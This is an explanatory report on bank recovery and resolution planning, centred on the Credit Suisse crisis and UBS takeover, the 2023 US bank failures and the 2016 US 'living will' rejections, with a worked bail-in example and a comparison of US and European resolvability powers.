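The ECB had noted that share issues and sales of subsidiaries can work well when only one bank is in trouble. Credit Suisse is a good test of this because its problems were largely its own. The fullest account is *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) by FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor. FINMA had approved the bank's recovery plan, so it had an interest in showing that it had pushed the bank hard.

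By spring 2022, Credit Suisse had made losses for three quarters in a row. A year earlier, it had lost about $5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it did business with, collapsed. FINMA had approved the bank's recovery plans because they met the legal requirements, but at the end of 2021 it told the bank to give more weight to how long the recovery options would take. It also objected that the plan showed the options' effects only for the group as a whole. The parent bank had the weakest capital in the group, and a fall in the value of its subsidiaries weakened it further.

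In April 2022, FINMA asked the board for emergency measures that the bank could carry out if things got worse. By May the group's CET1 ratio was 13.8 percent, below its own 14 percent target. The bank responded with several requests for regulatory relief. It also considered selling its asset management division or its securitized products business, which dealt in bonds backed by loans. In mid-July FINMA told the bank that these measures would not work fast enough in an emergency and asked it to hold more liquidity.

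Later that month, Credit Suisse reported a loss of about CHF 1.6 billion for the second quarter, replaced its chief executive and promised to present a new strategy on October 27. Managers did not want to take drastic measures in individual businesses until they had settled the strategy, so the crisis began before they had taken any.

On October 1, a tweet about problems at an unnamed investment bank set off rumors about Credit Suisse. On paper, the bank was well prepared for a run, with an average of CHF 227 billion in liquid assets and a liquidity coverage ratio of 192 percent in the third quarter. But clients withdrew about CHF 92 billion in October alone, almost exactly the CHF 91 billion of deposit outflows assumed in the ratio for 30 days of stress. Withdrawals then continued, reaching CHF 138 billion, or 37 percent of deposits, by the end of December. Wealthy clients with large deposits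 left much faster than regulators had assumed.

The bank had a separate plan for funding emergencies. It triggered the plan's first level on October 3 and the third and highest on November 1, after most of the October withdrawals had taken place. It needed several weeks to estimate how another rating downgrade would affect its liquidity. It also regularly underestimated withdrawals and overestimated the effects of its measures.

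Credit Suisse could have borrowed from the Swiss National Bank. It had prepared up to about CHF 50 billion of assets as collateral and tested the procedure every year. In October managers decided against an emergency loan because they feared it would stigmatize the bank. In December they came very close to borrowing several times, but again held back because they thought it would send the wrong signal. They also declined FINMA's offer to let the bank fall below its capital requirements temporarily during the restructuring.

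Some measures did work. Credit Suisse announced a CHF 4 billion share issue along with its new strategy, and shareholders approved the issue on November 23. Saudi National Bank bought enough shares to own 9.9 percent and became the largest shareholder. In early January 2023, Credit Suisse sold almost CHF 4 billion of long-term bonds. Withdrawals eased, and the bank rebuilt some of its liquidity.

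Meanwhile, FINMA was pressing for a sale of the entire group, which was not in the recovery plan. Managers agreed that this would be the best option if things got drastically worse, but they were slow to prepare for it, and FINMA had to intervene repeatedly before the bank assembled the documents a buyer would need to see. Managers drew up one plan for a sale with time to negotiate with several buyers and another for an emergency sale, in which they saw UBS as the only realistic Swiss buyer. In November the bank and the authorities also rehearsed the valuation that a bail-in would require.

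In February 2023 Credit Suisse reported a loss of CHF 7.3 billion for 2022, and clients hardly reacted. On March 9, it postponed its annual report after US regulators questioned its accounting controls. Silicon Valley Bank failed the next day. Within a week, clients were again withdrawing billions of francs a day, and Credit Suisse needed emergency loans and then a rescue.

### What markets prevented and what managers refused

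Market conditions caused some of the failures. When Credit Suisse tried to sell parts of its investment bank, it could not get close to the prices in its recovery plan. For other options, it could not find buyers in time or ran into operational obstacles. From the autumn it could hardly attract new funding or win back deposits, even by paying more.

These sales differed somewhat from the fire sales Shleifer and Vishny describe, because the other large banks were not all in trouble. Buyers probably had little reason to offer a good price to a seller that obviously needed the money. The successful share issue supports the ECB's view that a single troubled bank can still raise capital, but the sales show that prices can collapse without a system-wide crisis.

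The managers refused some options that they might have been able to carry out. They would not sell parts of the wealth management division or float part of the Swiss bank on the stock exchange, because both businesses were central to their strategy. The plan also provided for raising cash by selling assets and stopping new business, but they did little of this. They argued that such steps would bring bad publicity and reduce future earnings, and they worried that lower earnings would lead to more rating downgrades.

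That argument has some force, since a bank that sells its best businesses may survive the immediate crisis but earn too little afterwards. But a recovery plan is for when the strategy has already failed. If managers will consider only the options that fit their strategy, the plan overstates the bank's recovery capacity, even if they have estimated the prices carefully.

The central bank loan is harder to classify. The managers chose to delay borrowing, but they were worried about how the market would react, and they may have been right. Credit Suisse announced on the night of March 15 that it would borrow, and withdrawals rose from CHF 13.2 billion that day to CHF 17.1 billion the next. This does not show that the loan made the run worse, because on March 15 Saudi National Bank had also ruled out investing more. Borrowing in October, when the bank still had plenty of liquidity, might have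 looked like a precaution, or it might have made clients wonder why such a liquid bank needed help.

FINMA concluded that the measures in the plan were not enough to stabilize the bank. That is true of the measures the bank took, but nobody knows what the others would have achieved. The CHF 50 billion of prepared collateral could have covered little more than a third of the fourth quarter's withdrawals. Money was also only part of the problem, because clients left after years of scandals and changes of strategy even though the group met its capital and liquidity requirements throughout. Overall recovery capacity measures how far a bank can raise its ratios, but it is little guide to whether clients will trust the bank afterwards.

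Supervisors have since paid more attention to whether options would work in practice. FINMA said it would give more weight to timing and feasibility, and would require banks to show the effects on each company in the group. In the European Union, supervisors have made the usability and testing of recovery plans a central focus in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks urged to embed dry runs within broader risk management* (2026).

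Closer checks should catch overly optimistic prices, but they are less likely to catch managers who will later refuse to sell. The EBA's list of what makes an option feasible covers past experience, preparation, timing and obstacles, but not whether managers would be willing to use the option. At Credit Suisse, persistent pressure from FINMA did get the sale documents ready by March 2023. Without them, UBS could hardly have examined the bank and agreed to take it over within five days.

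## Can a failed bank be wound down the way its plan says?

By March 2023 the recovery measures at Credit Suisse had failed. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but chose not to use it. A few days earlier, US regulators had closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank with very little planning. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) regards the failures of early 2023 as the first large-scale test of the framework that governments agreed on after 2008.

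### From non-viability to a reopened bank

A resolution begins when the authority finds that the bank is no longer viable. In Switzerland, FINMA can step in if it has good reason to believe that a bank owes more than it owns or has serious liquidity problems. It can also do so if the bank misses a deadline for meeting its capital requirements. FINMA worked on the assumption that it would have two to four weeks' warning, which it could use to finish its documents and consult foreign authorities.

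The authority then needs to value the bank's assets, because their value determines the size of the loss and how much debt it must convert. Credit Suisse's systems could produce new mid-month accounts within five days. The first valuation may be provisional, with a final one to follow.

In the write-down that follows, shareholders take the first losses, then holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which a bank can write off or turn into shares in a crisis. If that is not enough, holders of bail-in bonds, which the bank issues for this purpose, also take losses. The authority cancels the old shares and converts the bail-in bonds into new shares, so the former bondholders become the owners. Swiss law requires compensation for creditors who end up worse off than in an ordinary liquidation.

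Authorities try to do most of this over a weekend, so that the bank can reopen on Monday with new capital and a credible plan for its future. The restructuring takes much longer. FINMA's plan for Credit Suisse was to sell or close most of the investment bank and concentrate on Swiss banking and wealth management.

### A bail-in in numbers

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It owes depositors 80, and has issued 10 of convertible bail-in bonds and 2 of AT1 bonds. The remaining 8 belongs to shareholders. It then loses 9 on its assets:

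| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Convertible bonds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| AT1 bonds | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | 0 | 11 |

The loss uses up the old equity of 8 and takes 1 from the AT1 bonds. The authority writes off the rest of the AT1 bonds and converts the bail-in bonds into shares. The bank reopens with assets of 91, deposits of 80 and equity of 11, up from 8 before the loss. The new shareholders gave up bonds with a face value of 10 for shares with a book value of 11, though investors may pay much less for shares in a bank that has just failed.

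If the loss is $L$ and the authority converts everything below the deposits, the new equity is:

$$E = (100 - L) - 80 = 20 - L$$

Depositors are therefore safe up to a loss of 20. But a bank with almost no equity cannot reopen, so if it needs at least 5 of equity, the bail-in works only for losses up to 15. If the bank had raised 10 from depositors instead of from convertible bonds, it would owe depositors 90 and have equity of only 1 after losing 9.

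The bail-in does not raise any cash, because converting a bond cancels a debt without bringing in money. Suppose the bank has 15 in cash and securities that it can sell at once. It still has 15 after the bail-in. It no longer has to pay interest on the bonds or repay them, but that does not help it meet withdrawals on Monday morning. If depositors ask for 20 that day, the bank cannot pay them from its own resources, even with equity of 11.

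### Bail-in, bridge bank or sale

Most plans for the largest international banks use a single point of entry. A typical group has a holding company that owns operating companies in many countries. The home authority intervenes only at the holding company, where investors hold the bail-in bonds, and the operating companies stay open. For this to work, the main subsidiaries also need loss-absorbing funds from the parent, so that their losses can pass up to it. The advantage is that one authority runs one set of proceedings, though foreign authorities still have to recognize its decisions.

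European plans usually keep the same company going and give its bondholders new shares in it, an approach called an "open-bank" bail-in. In American plans, the FDIC moves the operating companies into a temporary new company, called a bridge bank, and leaves the old shareholders behind. It can run the bridge bank for a while and sell all or part of it. The bondholders receive their shares later. The economic result is much the same, but the authority has more time to settle the creditors' claims. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a report for the Swiss finance ministry, a bridge bank might have given FINMA time to reduce the legal risks or arrange a sale.

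A sale gives a failed bank's customers an owner they already trust. A&O Shearman's *FSB practices paper on the operationalisation of transfer tools* (2025) explains that the authority has to decide which parts to transfer, keep shared services running and find buyers quickly without alarming depositors. The authority also needs a buyer that is large enough, and the sale makes that buyer even larger. Clancy (2025), in *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals*, reported an FSB view that the biggest banks might already be too large to take on another bank's assets.

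### The weekend at Credit Suisse

FINMA began drafting the documents for restructuring Credit Suisse in October 2022, after the first run, and aimed to be ready to act within seven to ten days. About 70 people from the authorities took part in an exercise that November. By early February 2023, FINMA judged the documents 90 percent ready. It could complete the rest only shortly before using them.

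On Wednesday, March 15, FINMA told the bank to check the plan and improve it by the next evening. The bank sent its comments on Friday morning, and only under pressure. Early on Saturday, foreign authorities received English translations. Late that evening they assured FINMA verbally that they saw no obstacles in their countries, although legal questions about the US bondholders remained. On Sunday the papers were ready to sign.

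The plan was a full bail-in. FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, written off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds and converted about CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds into shares. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank would have reopened on Monday with a CET1 ratio of about 44 percent. FINMA had also arranged for a new board chair. But writing off and converting these bonds would not have given the bank any cash, so the plan depended on a government-guaranteed loan of up to CHF 100 billion from the Swiss National Bank.

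Instead, UBS agreed on Sunday to buy Credit Suisse. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. Credit Suisse's owners received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares. The government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. The central bank provided the two banks with credit lines of up to CHF 250 billion.

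The public support triggered a clause in the AT1 contracts, and FINMA ordered the bank to write off all of those bonds. The outcome was very different from a bail-in. Shareholders kept something, even though AT1 holders would normally rank ahead of them, and investors in the CHF 57 billion of bonds meant for a bail-in lost nothing.

The state did not lose money. Credit Suisse repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee against losses in August. The state earned about CHF 200 million in fees. But it had taken a considerable risk, which resolution plans are supposed to make unnecessary.

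### Did the unused plan fail its test?

The FSB concluded that resolution planning had given the Swiss authorities an "executable alternative" to the merger. The foreign authorities had confirmed they were ready to support that alternative, and the review found no material obstacle to it. Having a finished plan probably also helped in the merger negotiations, because Credit Suisse's shareholders could expect nothing from a bail-in. The FSB does not make this argument. Its review was not fully independent, since the FSB wrote the international standard and consulted the authorities involved.

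Critics concluded instead that the authorities apparently did not trust their plan, since it was made for exactly this situation and they still preferred emergency law. The Expert Group on Banking Stability reports that foreign supervisors were surprised and even disappointed, and that some now had less confidence that Switzerland would carry out a planned resolution of UBS. Doubts grew when the Financial Times ran a shortened interview with the Swiss finance minister under the headline claim that the rules do not work. The Expert Group left open whether the plan could have worked.

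The Swiss authorities gave several reasons for choosing a merger with UBS over resolution. Mergers are familiar, whereas nobody had carried out a bail-in of a global bank. The authorities also expected the merger to restore confidence at once. After a bail-in, customers would still have been dealing with Credit Suisse, and Urban Angehrn, then head of FINMA, thought resolution would have damaged its reputation further. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the central bank, considered the markets too fragile for a resolution, which he warned could have set off a global financial crisis.

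FINMA also pointed out that the merger kept the bail-in bonds in reserve. They could still have absorbed losses if the merger had failed, whereas a failed bail-in would have left only bankruptcy. This is a reasonable argument for trying the merger first, but it applies in almost any crisis where a buyer exists, so an authority that follows it might never use a bail-in while it has an alternative.

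The danger to other banks is harder to judge. Most of the foreign officials and private institutions the Expert Group interviewed thought it much less serious than the Swiss authorities did. The FSB spoke to 13 large investors, who said the market had generally expected a bail-in. But all these interviews took place in the summer of 2023, when markets had calmed. Switzerland's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. That supports the decision to act, but does not show whether a bail-in would have worked as well.

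The events support a narrower claim than either side makes. The authorities could value the bank, prepare the legal documents and coordinate with their foreign counterparts in time, which is an achievement compared with Lehman. Nobody knows whether clients would have stayed if the bank had reopened under the plan. The plan also could not have been carried out under ordinary Swiss law, because the loan it relied on required emergency legislation.

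### Three American failures

The US banks were smaller than Credit Suisse, and the authorities knew much less about how to resolve them. The separate FDIC rule required plans from insured banks once they reached $100 billion in assets, which Silicon Valley Bank did only in 2021.

| Bank | Assets | Resolution plan at failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | First plan, filed in December 2022 and still under review | Closed March 10; bridge bank; sale after two weeks |
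| Signature Bank | $110 billion | None; first plan due in June 2023 | Closed March 12; bridge bank; sale of most deposits after one week |
| First Republic | About $230 billion | Third plan, filed around December 2022 and still under review | Closed May 1; sale to JPMorgan Chase the same day |

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and most could move their money at once to accounts they had elsewhere. On March 8 the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on securities it had sold and a plan to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they were about to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of March 10. The two sums together were well over half of the bank's deposits. The bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have the right collateral in place.

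The FDIC had no time to look for a buyer. It moved the insured deposits into a new bank and told uninsured depositors they would get part of their money within a week. Depositors at other banks then began to move their money. Signature was also suffering a run and could not have met withdrawals on Monday.

On Sunday, March 12, the authorities changed course and used an exception in the law, meant for threats to the whole financial system, to protect every depositor at both banks. The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits would cost $15.8 billion, which it would recover from the banking industry. The Federal Reserve also set up a program that lent to banks against the face value of their bonds, even if the market price was lower.

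The FDIC improvised some of its response, but it already had instructions for running bridge banks and had practiced with its staff, so it could quickly appoint new managers and keep both banks open. Some trading partners were reluctant to deal with a bridge bank because they didn't know what one was. The FDIC had to write to financial institutions to explain that existing contracts were still valid.

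First Republic lasted another seven weeks, and the FDIC had a buyer ready when it closed. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits, so the authorities did not need the exception. The FDIC still expected to lose about $13 billion.

These resolutions went partly as intended, since shareholders lost their investments and unsecured creditors other than depositors took losses. But within a weekend, the authorities gave up on imposing losses on uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Uninsured depositors at a smaller bank might not receive the same protection.

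The FSB thinks that long-term debt, which these banks did not have to issue, could have prevented the runs or made them much smaller. In the bail-in example, the bank reopens with equity of 11 if it has such debt and 1 if it doesn't. The debt would certainly have given the FDIC more resources to resolve the banks. It is less certain that it would have stopped depositors from leaving, because a company that needs to pay its staff on Friday may withdraw its money even if it expects to get it all back eventually.

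### What a resolution needs besides a plan

Liquidity was the most obvious need. A public liquidity backstop is temporary public lending to a bank in resolution that cannot borrow elsewhere. The bank is supposed to use its own liquid assets and private lenders first, but *Public support for bank resolution* (2025) points out that public money may sometimes still be necessary. Ordinary central bank loans require good collateral, which a bank in a run may have used up. For Credit Suisse, the Swiss authorities created one credit line protected only by priority over other creditors and another that also had a government guarantee.

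They did so in a few days because officials had already prepared a draft law. But the government had been slow to act. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) reports that the FSB recommended a backstop in 2016 and that FINMA and the central bank wanted one by 2018. The Swiss government did not agree on the backstop's main features until spring 2022, and the bill was still before parliament in December 2024.

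Many other countries are not ready either. An FSB review of 19 jurisdictions in October 2026 found that only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). China's rescue funds were below their target size, and its central bank had not finished arranging how it would lend to the deposit insurance fund. Colliander (2026) reported in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg* that the EU's banking union received the second-lowest rating. Its resolution fund has no backstop of its own, and one bank, Nordea, is nine times the fund's size.

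Even if the state gets its money back, a backstop may encourage banks and their creditors to take more risks because they expect public lending. The FSB therefore wants strict conditions and a way to recover any losses. This risk does not mean that governments should leave the terms until a crisis. Credit Suisse received very large public loans without a permanent backstop, so governments that set no terms in advance may still end up lending, on terms agreed over a weekend.

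A bail-in also has to be valid in other countries. US investors held many of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds, and under US law, exchanging those bonds for shares counts as a sale of securities. The bank would have had to register the new shares, which takes far longer than a weekend, or qualify for an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. FINMA was reasonably confident that the exemption applied, but SEC staff thought the required disclosures would be difficult to prepare over a weekend unless the bank had done much of the work beforehand.

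The authorities still faced lawsuits after choosing the merger. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reported that a court had cancelled FINMA's write-down of the AT1 bonds. That case was still pending in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) explains that, in a separate case, Switzerland's supreme court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. Under Swiss law, creditors who successfully challenge a restructuring plan can win compensation but cannot undo the resolution, so in that respect the bail-in might have been legally safer than the merger that replaced it.

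Authorities also need more than one option. FINMA had prepared an open-bank bail-in in great detail, but neither it nor its foreign counterparts had planned to sell the whole bank in resolution, because they thought Credit Suisse was too large and complex. The Bank of England was more flexible with Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, which lost about 30 percent of its deposits in five or six hours on March 10. Its existing plan was to put the subsidiary into ordinary insolvency, but over the weekend it prepared for both that and a sale, and on Monday it transferred the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. This case was much easier because the subsidiary had only about £11.6 billion in assets. UBS has about CHF 100 billion of bail-in bonds, but there is no other large Swiss bank that could buy it.

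Finally, the plan works only if the authorities are willing to carry it out. In Switzerland, only FINMA can legally start a resolution, but only the central bank can supply the cash, and only the government can use emergency law. The Expert Group says the central bank has a de facto veto, although it found that the central bank never questioned the need to lend to Credit Suisse. It suggested that the finance ministry could make the final decision on FINMA's proposal, or that the central bank could give FINMA a binding figure for its lending before a resolution starts.

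## What can regulators make a bank change before it fails?

An authority that has one weekend to resolve a bank has little time to reorganise it. It cannot move the payments business into a separate company or persuade hundreds of suppliers to change their contracts by Monday. Authorities therefore assess a bank's resolvability while it is still healthy, asking whether they could wind it down or restructure it without severe disruption or public money. If they find an obstacle, they can tell the bank to remove it, and some can restrict the bank's business until it does.

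### What a resolvability assessment examines

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* describes how US regulators judged the plans that the eight largest domestic banks filed in July 2015. The regulators concentrated on capital, liquidity, governance, operations, legal structure, derivatives and the banks' response to earlier criticism. European authorities cover much the same ground, but they usually plan for a bail-in, whereas the American plans assume bankruptcy.

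A banking group needs enough capital and debt to absorb its losses, and it needs them in the right company within the group. Suppose a group has 10 units of these resources and two subsidiaries. If the parent gives each subsidiary 5 in advance and one loses 8, that subsidiary is 3 short while the other has 5 it does not need. If the parent keeps all 10, it can send 8 to the subsidiary in trouble, but the parent's creditors may go to court to stop a payment made just before bankruptcy. The regulators examined how each bank divided its resources and whether it could support its subsidiaries without interference from creditors.

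In the typical American plan, the parent goes bankrupt while its subsidiaries carry on. Because the subsidiaries need cash to do so, the parent must file while the group still has plenty of money. As with a recovery threshold, the bank has to allow for what it will lose before it can act. A hypothetical bank that needs $60 billion to get through resolution, loses $10 billion a day and takes three days to prepare the filing must start when it still has $90 billion. The regulators checked whether each bank had tied its decision to file to an estimate of the cash and capital it would need afterwards. Directors may find such a trigger very hard to obey, because they would be filing for bankruptcy while the bank could still pay everyone. Credit Suisse's managers hesitated for months even over an ordinary central bank loan.

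The review of operations covers shared services, collateral and financial data. A subsidiary may depend on computers, staff or software licenses that belong to another part of the group, so the bank needs a plan for keeping these services going. It also has to know which securities it has pledged to whom and what they are worth. Its systems must produce financial data for each legal entity, because courts and resolution authorities deal with companies rather than the business lines managers tend to think in. Without that data, the bank cannot tell an authority which of its companies is insolvent.

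Legal structure matters for a similar reason. An authority can sell a business fairly quickly if it sits in one company with its own accounts and staff, but if it is spread over thirty companies that do other things as well, someone first has to separate it from their other operations. The regulators wanted banks to adopt criteria for a simpler structure and apply them in everyday decisions, such as where to book a new business. They also wanted banks to have options for selling or closing particular operations under different market conditions.

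Finally, the regulators looked for triggers that would alert the board in time to start the plan, and for "playbooks" that set out the steps to take. They could check much of this on paper, but only a rehearsal can show whether a bank's staff can produce the data or follow the playbook.

### From a shortcoming to a forced sale

US regulators sort the weaknesses they find into shortcomings and deficiencies. The current rule, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a shortcoming as a weakness or gap that raises questions about the feasibility of the plan but is not a deficiency in the eyes of both agencies. A deficiency is more serious and could undermine the plan. A bank that does not repair a deficiency faces increasingly severe measures, which Congress laid down in section 165(d)(5) of the Dodd-Frank Act:

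| Stage | What the agencies have found | What the bank faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcoming | A weakness that raises questions about feasibility | It must deal with the weakness, usually by its next full plan |
| Deficiency | A weakness that both agencies think could undermine the plan | It must send in a repaired plan by a deadline |
| Restriction | Both agencies agree that the repair is inadequate | Stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or limits on growth, activities or operations |
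| Divestiture | The deficiency remains two years after the restriction began | The agencies may order it to sell assets or operations |

Before ordering a sale, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators. They must also act jointly at every stage, starting with the finding of a deficiency. Under the 2016 framework, both agencies had to agree that there was a deficiency, but either could decide that the bank had fixed it. Requiring both to agree before acting against a bank protects it from one overzealous regulator, but also lets a lenient one block action.

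### The rejections of 2016

On April 13, 2016, the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They found that each plan was, in the words of the law, "not credible" or would not help to resolve the bank in an orderly way under the bankruptcy code. The banks had until October 1 to fix the deficiencies. JPMorgan, for example, lacked suitable models for estimating the liquidity it would need, and its internal structure would make it harder to resolve, according to Gulf Times' *US banking agencies reject five big banks living wills*.

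The Federal Reserve and FDIC disagreed about two other banks, according to their *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Because neither rejection was joint, the two banks had to address only shortcomings, by July 2017. Citigroup's was the only one of the eight plans that neither agency rejected, though it also had shortcomings.

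These split decisions suggest that credibility is partly a matter of judgment. The two agencies had coordinated their reviews closely and compared their factual findings, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the plans of two of the world's largest securities dealers. A difference in strictness alone would not explain this, because the stricter agency should have rejected both plans.

Four of the five rejected banks repaired their deficiencies in time. Wells Fargo repaired its governance but not its legal structure or shared services, so on December 13, 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC barred it from setting up international bank entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. If its revised plan, due by March 31, 2017, was still inadequate, the agencies would freeze the size of its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at the level of September 30, 2016 (*Agencies announce determinations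 on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016).

Wells Fargo sent in a revised plan in March, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on April 24, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017). The restrictions had lasted a little over four months. They were mild because they stopped the bank from adding to its structure but left its existing business alone, and because Wells Fargo was mainly a domestic bank. The threat of a freeze on assets, and eventually of forced sales, may have mattered more.

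The episode is decent evidence that the law can make banks act, since four banks did so under threat of a penalty and the fifth did so after receiving one. It is weaker evidence that the banks became easier to wind down, because the agencies that demanded the repairs also judged them, and none of the five banks has since failed and tested the repairs.

But the process was slow. Wells Fargo filed its plan in July 2015, and the agencies accepted the repairs almost 22 months later. Silicon Valley Bank failed three months after filing its first plan. A review every year or two can change how a bank is structured, but it will not catch a bank that grows quickly and collapses between filings.

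Ten years after the rejections, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reported on May 22 that the plans the eight largest domestic banks had filed in July 2025 contained no shortcomings or deficiencies. The plans of 56 foreign banks had none either. The agencies also decided that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had dealt with the derivatives weaknesses in their 2023 plans.

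The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reported that Jonathan Gould, who had questioned the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks, abstained from the vote to release the letters because of problems with the planning process. A clean result could mean that banks have solved the problems regulators know about or that regulators have become easier to satisfy, and the letters' overall verdict does not show which. The repaired derivatives weaknesses are at least evidence of specific work by four banks. The result also came while US regulators were proposing to cut some planning requirements.

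### Wider powers in Europe

European authorities can order a wider range of changes. Under Article 17 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, the resolution authority tells a bank about any substantive impediments it has found to resolving that bank. The bank normally has four months to propose a remedy. If the authority thinks the proposal will not work, it can choose a different measure and require the bank to carry it out.

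The authority can make a bank write service agreements for its critical functions, reduce its exposures or issue more debt for a bail-in. It can also order the bank to sell particular assets, to stop an activity or a new product, or to change its legal structure so that critical functions can be separated. Unlike the American agencies, it does not have to wait two years before forcing a sale. But it must explain why the bank's own proposal was inadequate and consider the order's effect on the bank's business. The bank can appeal the order.

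These limits exist because the bank has not failed and may never fail. Ordering it to sell a profitable business is sure to cost money now, but helps only in a failure that may be unlikely. If a reorganization costs €200 million and would save the public €10 billion in a failure, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of that failure over the life of the new structure is above 2 percent. Nobody knows that probability very well, and the bank will tend to estimate it low because its shareholders pay the cost while outsiders receive most of the benefit.

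The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU's central resolution authority, can require the largest banks in the euro area to change before they fail. It applies much of its pressure without issuing a formal order. In 2020 it published its expectations in seven areas, including bail-in debt, funding, data, communication and the separation of businesses, and gave banks until the end of 2023 to meet them. Its published progress reports cover banks as a group, so an outsider cannot easily tell which bank is behind or how hard the SRB has pushed it.

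Under the Bank of England's Resolvability Assessment Framework, a large bank has to show that it has adequate financial resources for resolution, can keep operating while the authorities restructure it, and can coordinate and communicate with everyone involved. Each bank assesses itself and publishes a summary, and the Bank of England then publishes its own findings, naming the banks concerned. In the first round, in June 2022, it found shortcomings at three of the eight major British banks (HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered). In the second, in August 2024, it reported further progress but still asked for improvements.

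Publishing the results takes little effort and puts pressure on a bank, because investors and rival banks can read them. But publishing is easiest when nothing is wrong. A supervisor that found a serious obstacle at a bank already losing deposits might well hesitate to publish it.

Switzerland first tried rewarding banks for improvements beyond the legal minimum. FINMA's *Assessment process for UBS’s resolvability* explains that from 2016 to 2022, UBS and Credit Suisse could earn a rebate on the loss-absorbing debt they had to hold in case they failed. Both reached the maximum rebate.

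The rebate had some logic, since a bank that is easy to wind down should lose less value when it fails and so need less debt to absorb the losses. But it made the system depend heavily on FINMA's assessment. If the assessment was too generous, the bank would be hard to resolve and would also have less debt available for a bail-in. Credit Suisse had earned the full rebate by 2022, but in March 2023 the Swiss authorities chose not to resolve it. The government did not rely on resolution even for a bank with the top mark for resolvability, though this does not prove the rebate was undeserved, since FINMA regarded the bank's plan as ready.

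Since January 1, 2023, FINMA has instead been able to penalize a bank that cannot remove an obstacle by the deadline, by requiring it to hold more loss-absorbing debt or more liquidity. This matches the risk better, because the bank that is hardest to resolve has to hold the most.

### What banks have rebuilt

Resolution planning has led banks to make physical and legal changes as well as write documents. By 2016, all eight of the largest US banks had signed an industry agreement that temporarily stops trading partners from cancelling certain derivatives contracts when a bank enters resolution. Lehman's partners could end many of their contracts as soon as it filed for bankruptcy. Many of the eight banks' holding companies had also issued substantial long-term debt that could absorb losses after a bankruptcy.

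Many banks also changed their contracts so that important suppliers must continue their service even if the bank's parent has gone bankrupt, as long as the bank itself keeps its side of the contract. A bank that has run out of cash cannot do that for long, so it could still lose the service.

Banking groups often put their internal services in a separate service company, which employs the staff, owns the systems, and sells services to the group's other companies under written contracts. UBS Business Solutions does this for UBS. If the parent fails, the service company can keep serving the subsidiaries, including any that have a new owner. The arrangement concentrates risk in the service company, so it needs enough money of its own to keep operating if its customers pay late for a time.

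The Swiss banks made the largest structural change. UBS moved its Swiss retail and corporate banking into a separate subsidiary, UBS Switzerland, in 2015, and Credit Suisse did the same in 2016. This was meant to let the Swiss subsidiary continue critical functions such as domestic payments and lending on its own if the rest of the group collapsed. Swiss law required each bank to explain how this would work in an "emergency plan", in addition to the recovery plan and FINMA's own resolution plan. The emergency plan applies if both recovery and resolution fail.

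Separate subsidiaries make a bank easier to divide, but they can also make it harder for the bank to survive. Each subsidiary needs its own capital and liquidity, and money locked up in one cannot be used to help another, as in the example of the subsidiary that is 3 short. Separation also leaves open what happens to everything outside the protected subsidiary, which has turned out to be the weak point of the Swiss emergency plans.

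### UBS after the takeover

UBS's rescue of Credit Suisse avoided a resolution, but it made UBS's own plans out of date and a future resolution harder to plan. According to FINMA's *UBS resolution reporting* (2024), the regulator found that the integration had created new obstacles and suspended its approval of UBS's recovery and emergency plans. Switzerland's only remaining global bank therefore went more than two years without an approved recovery plan.

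By September 2025, the position had improved. UBS had merged the two parent banks and the two Swiss subsidiaries, which left fewer companies to deal with. FINMA judged in its *UBS resolution report* (2025) that it could recapitalize and resolve UBS through a bail-in of the holding company. It also found that the emergency plan largely met the legal requirements but could not yet be carried out.

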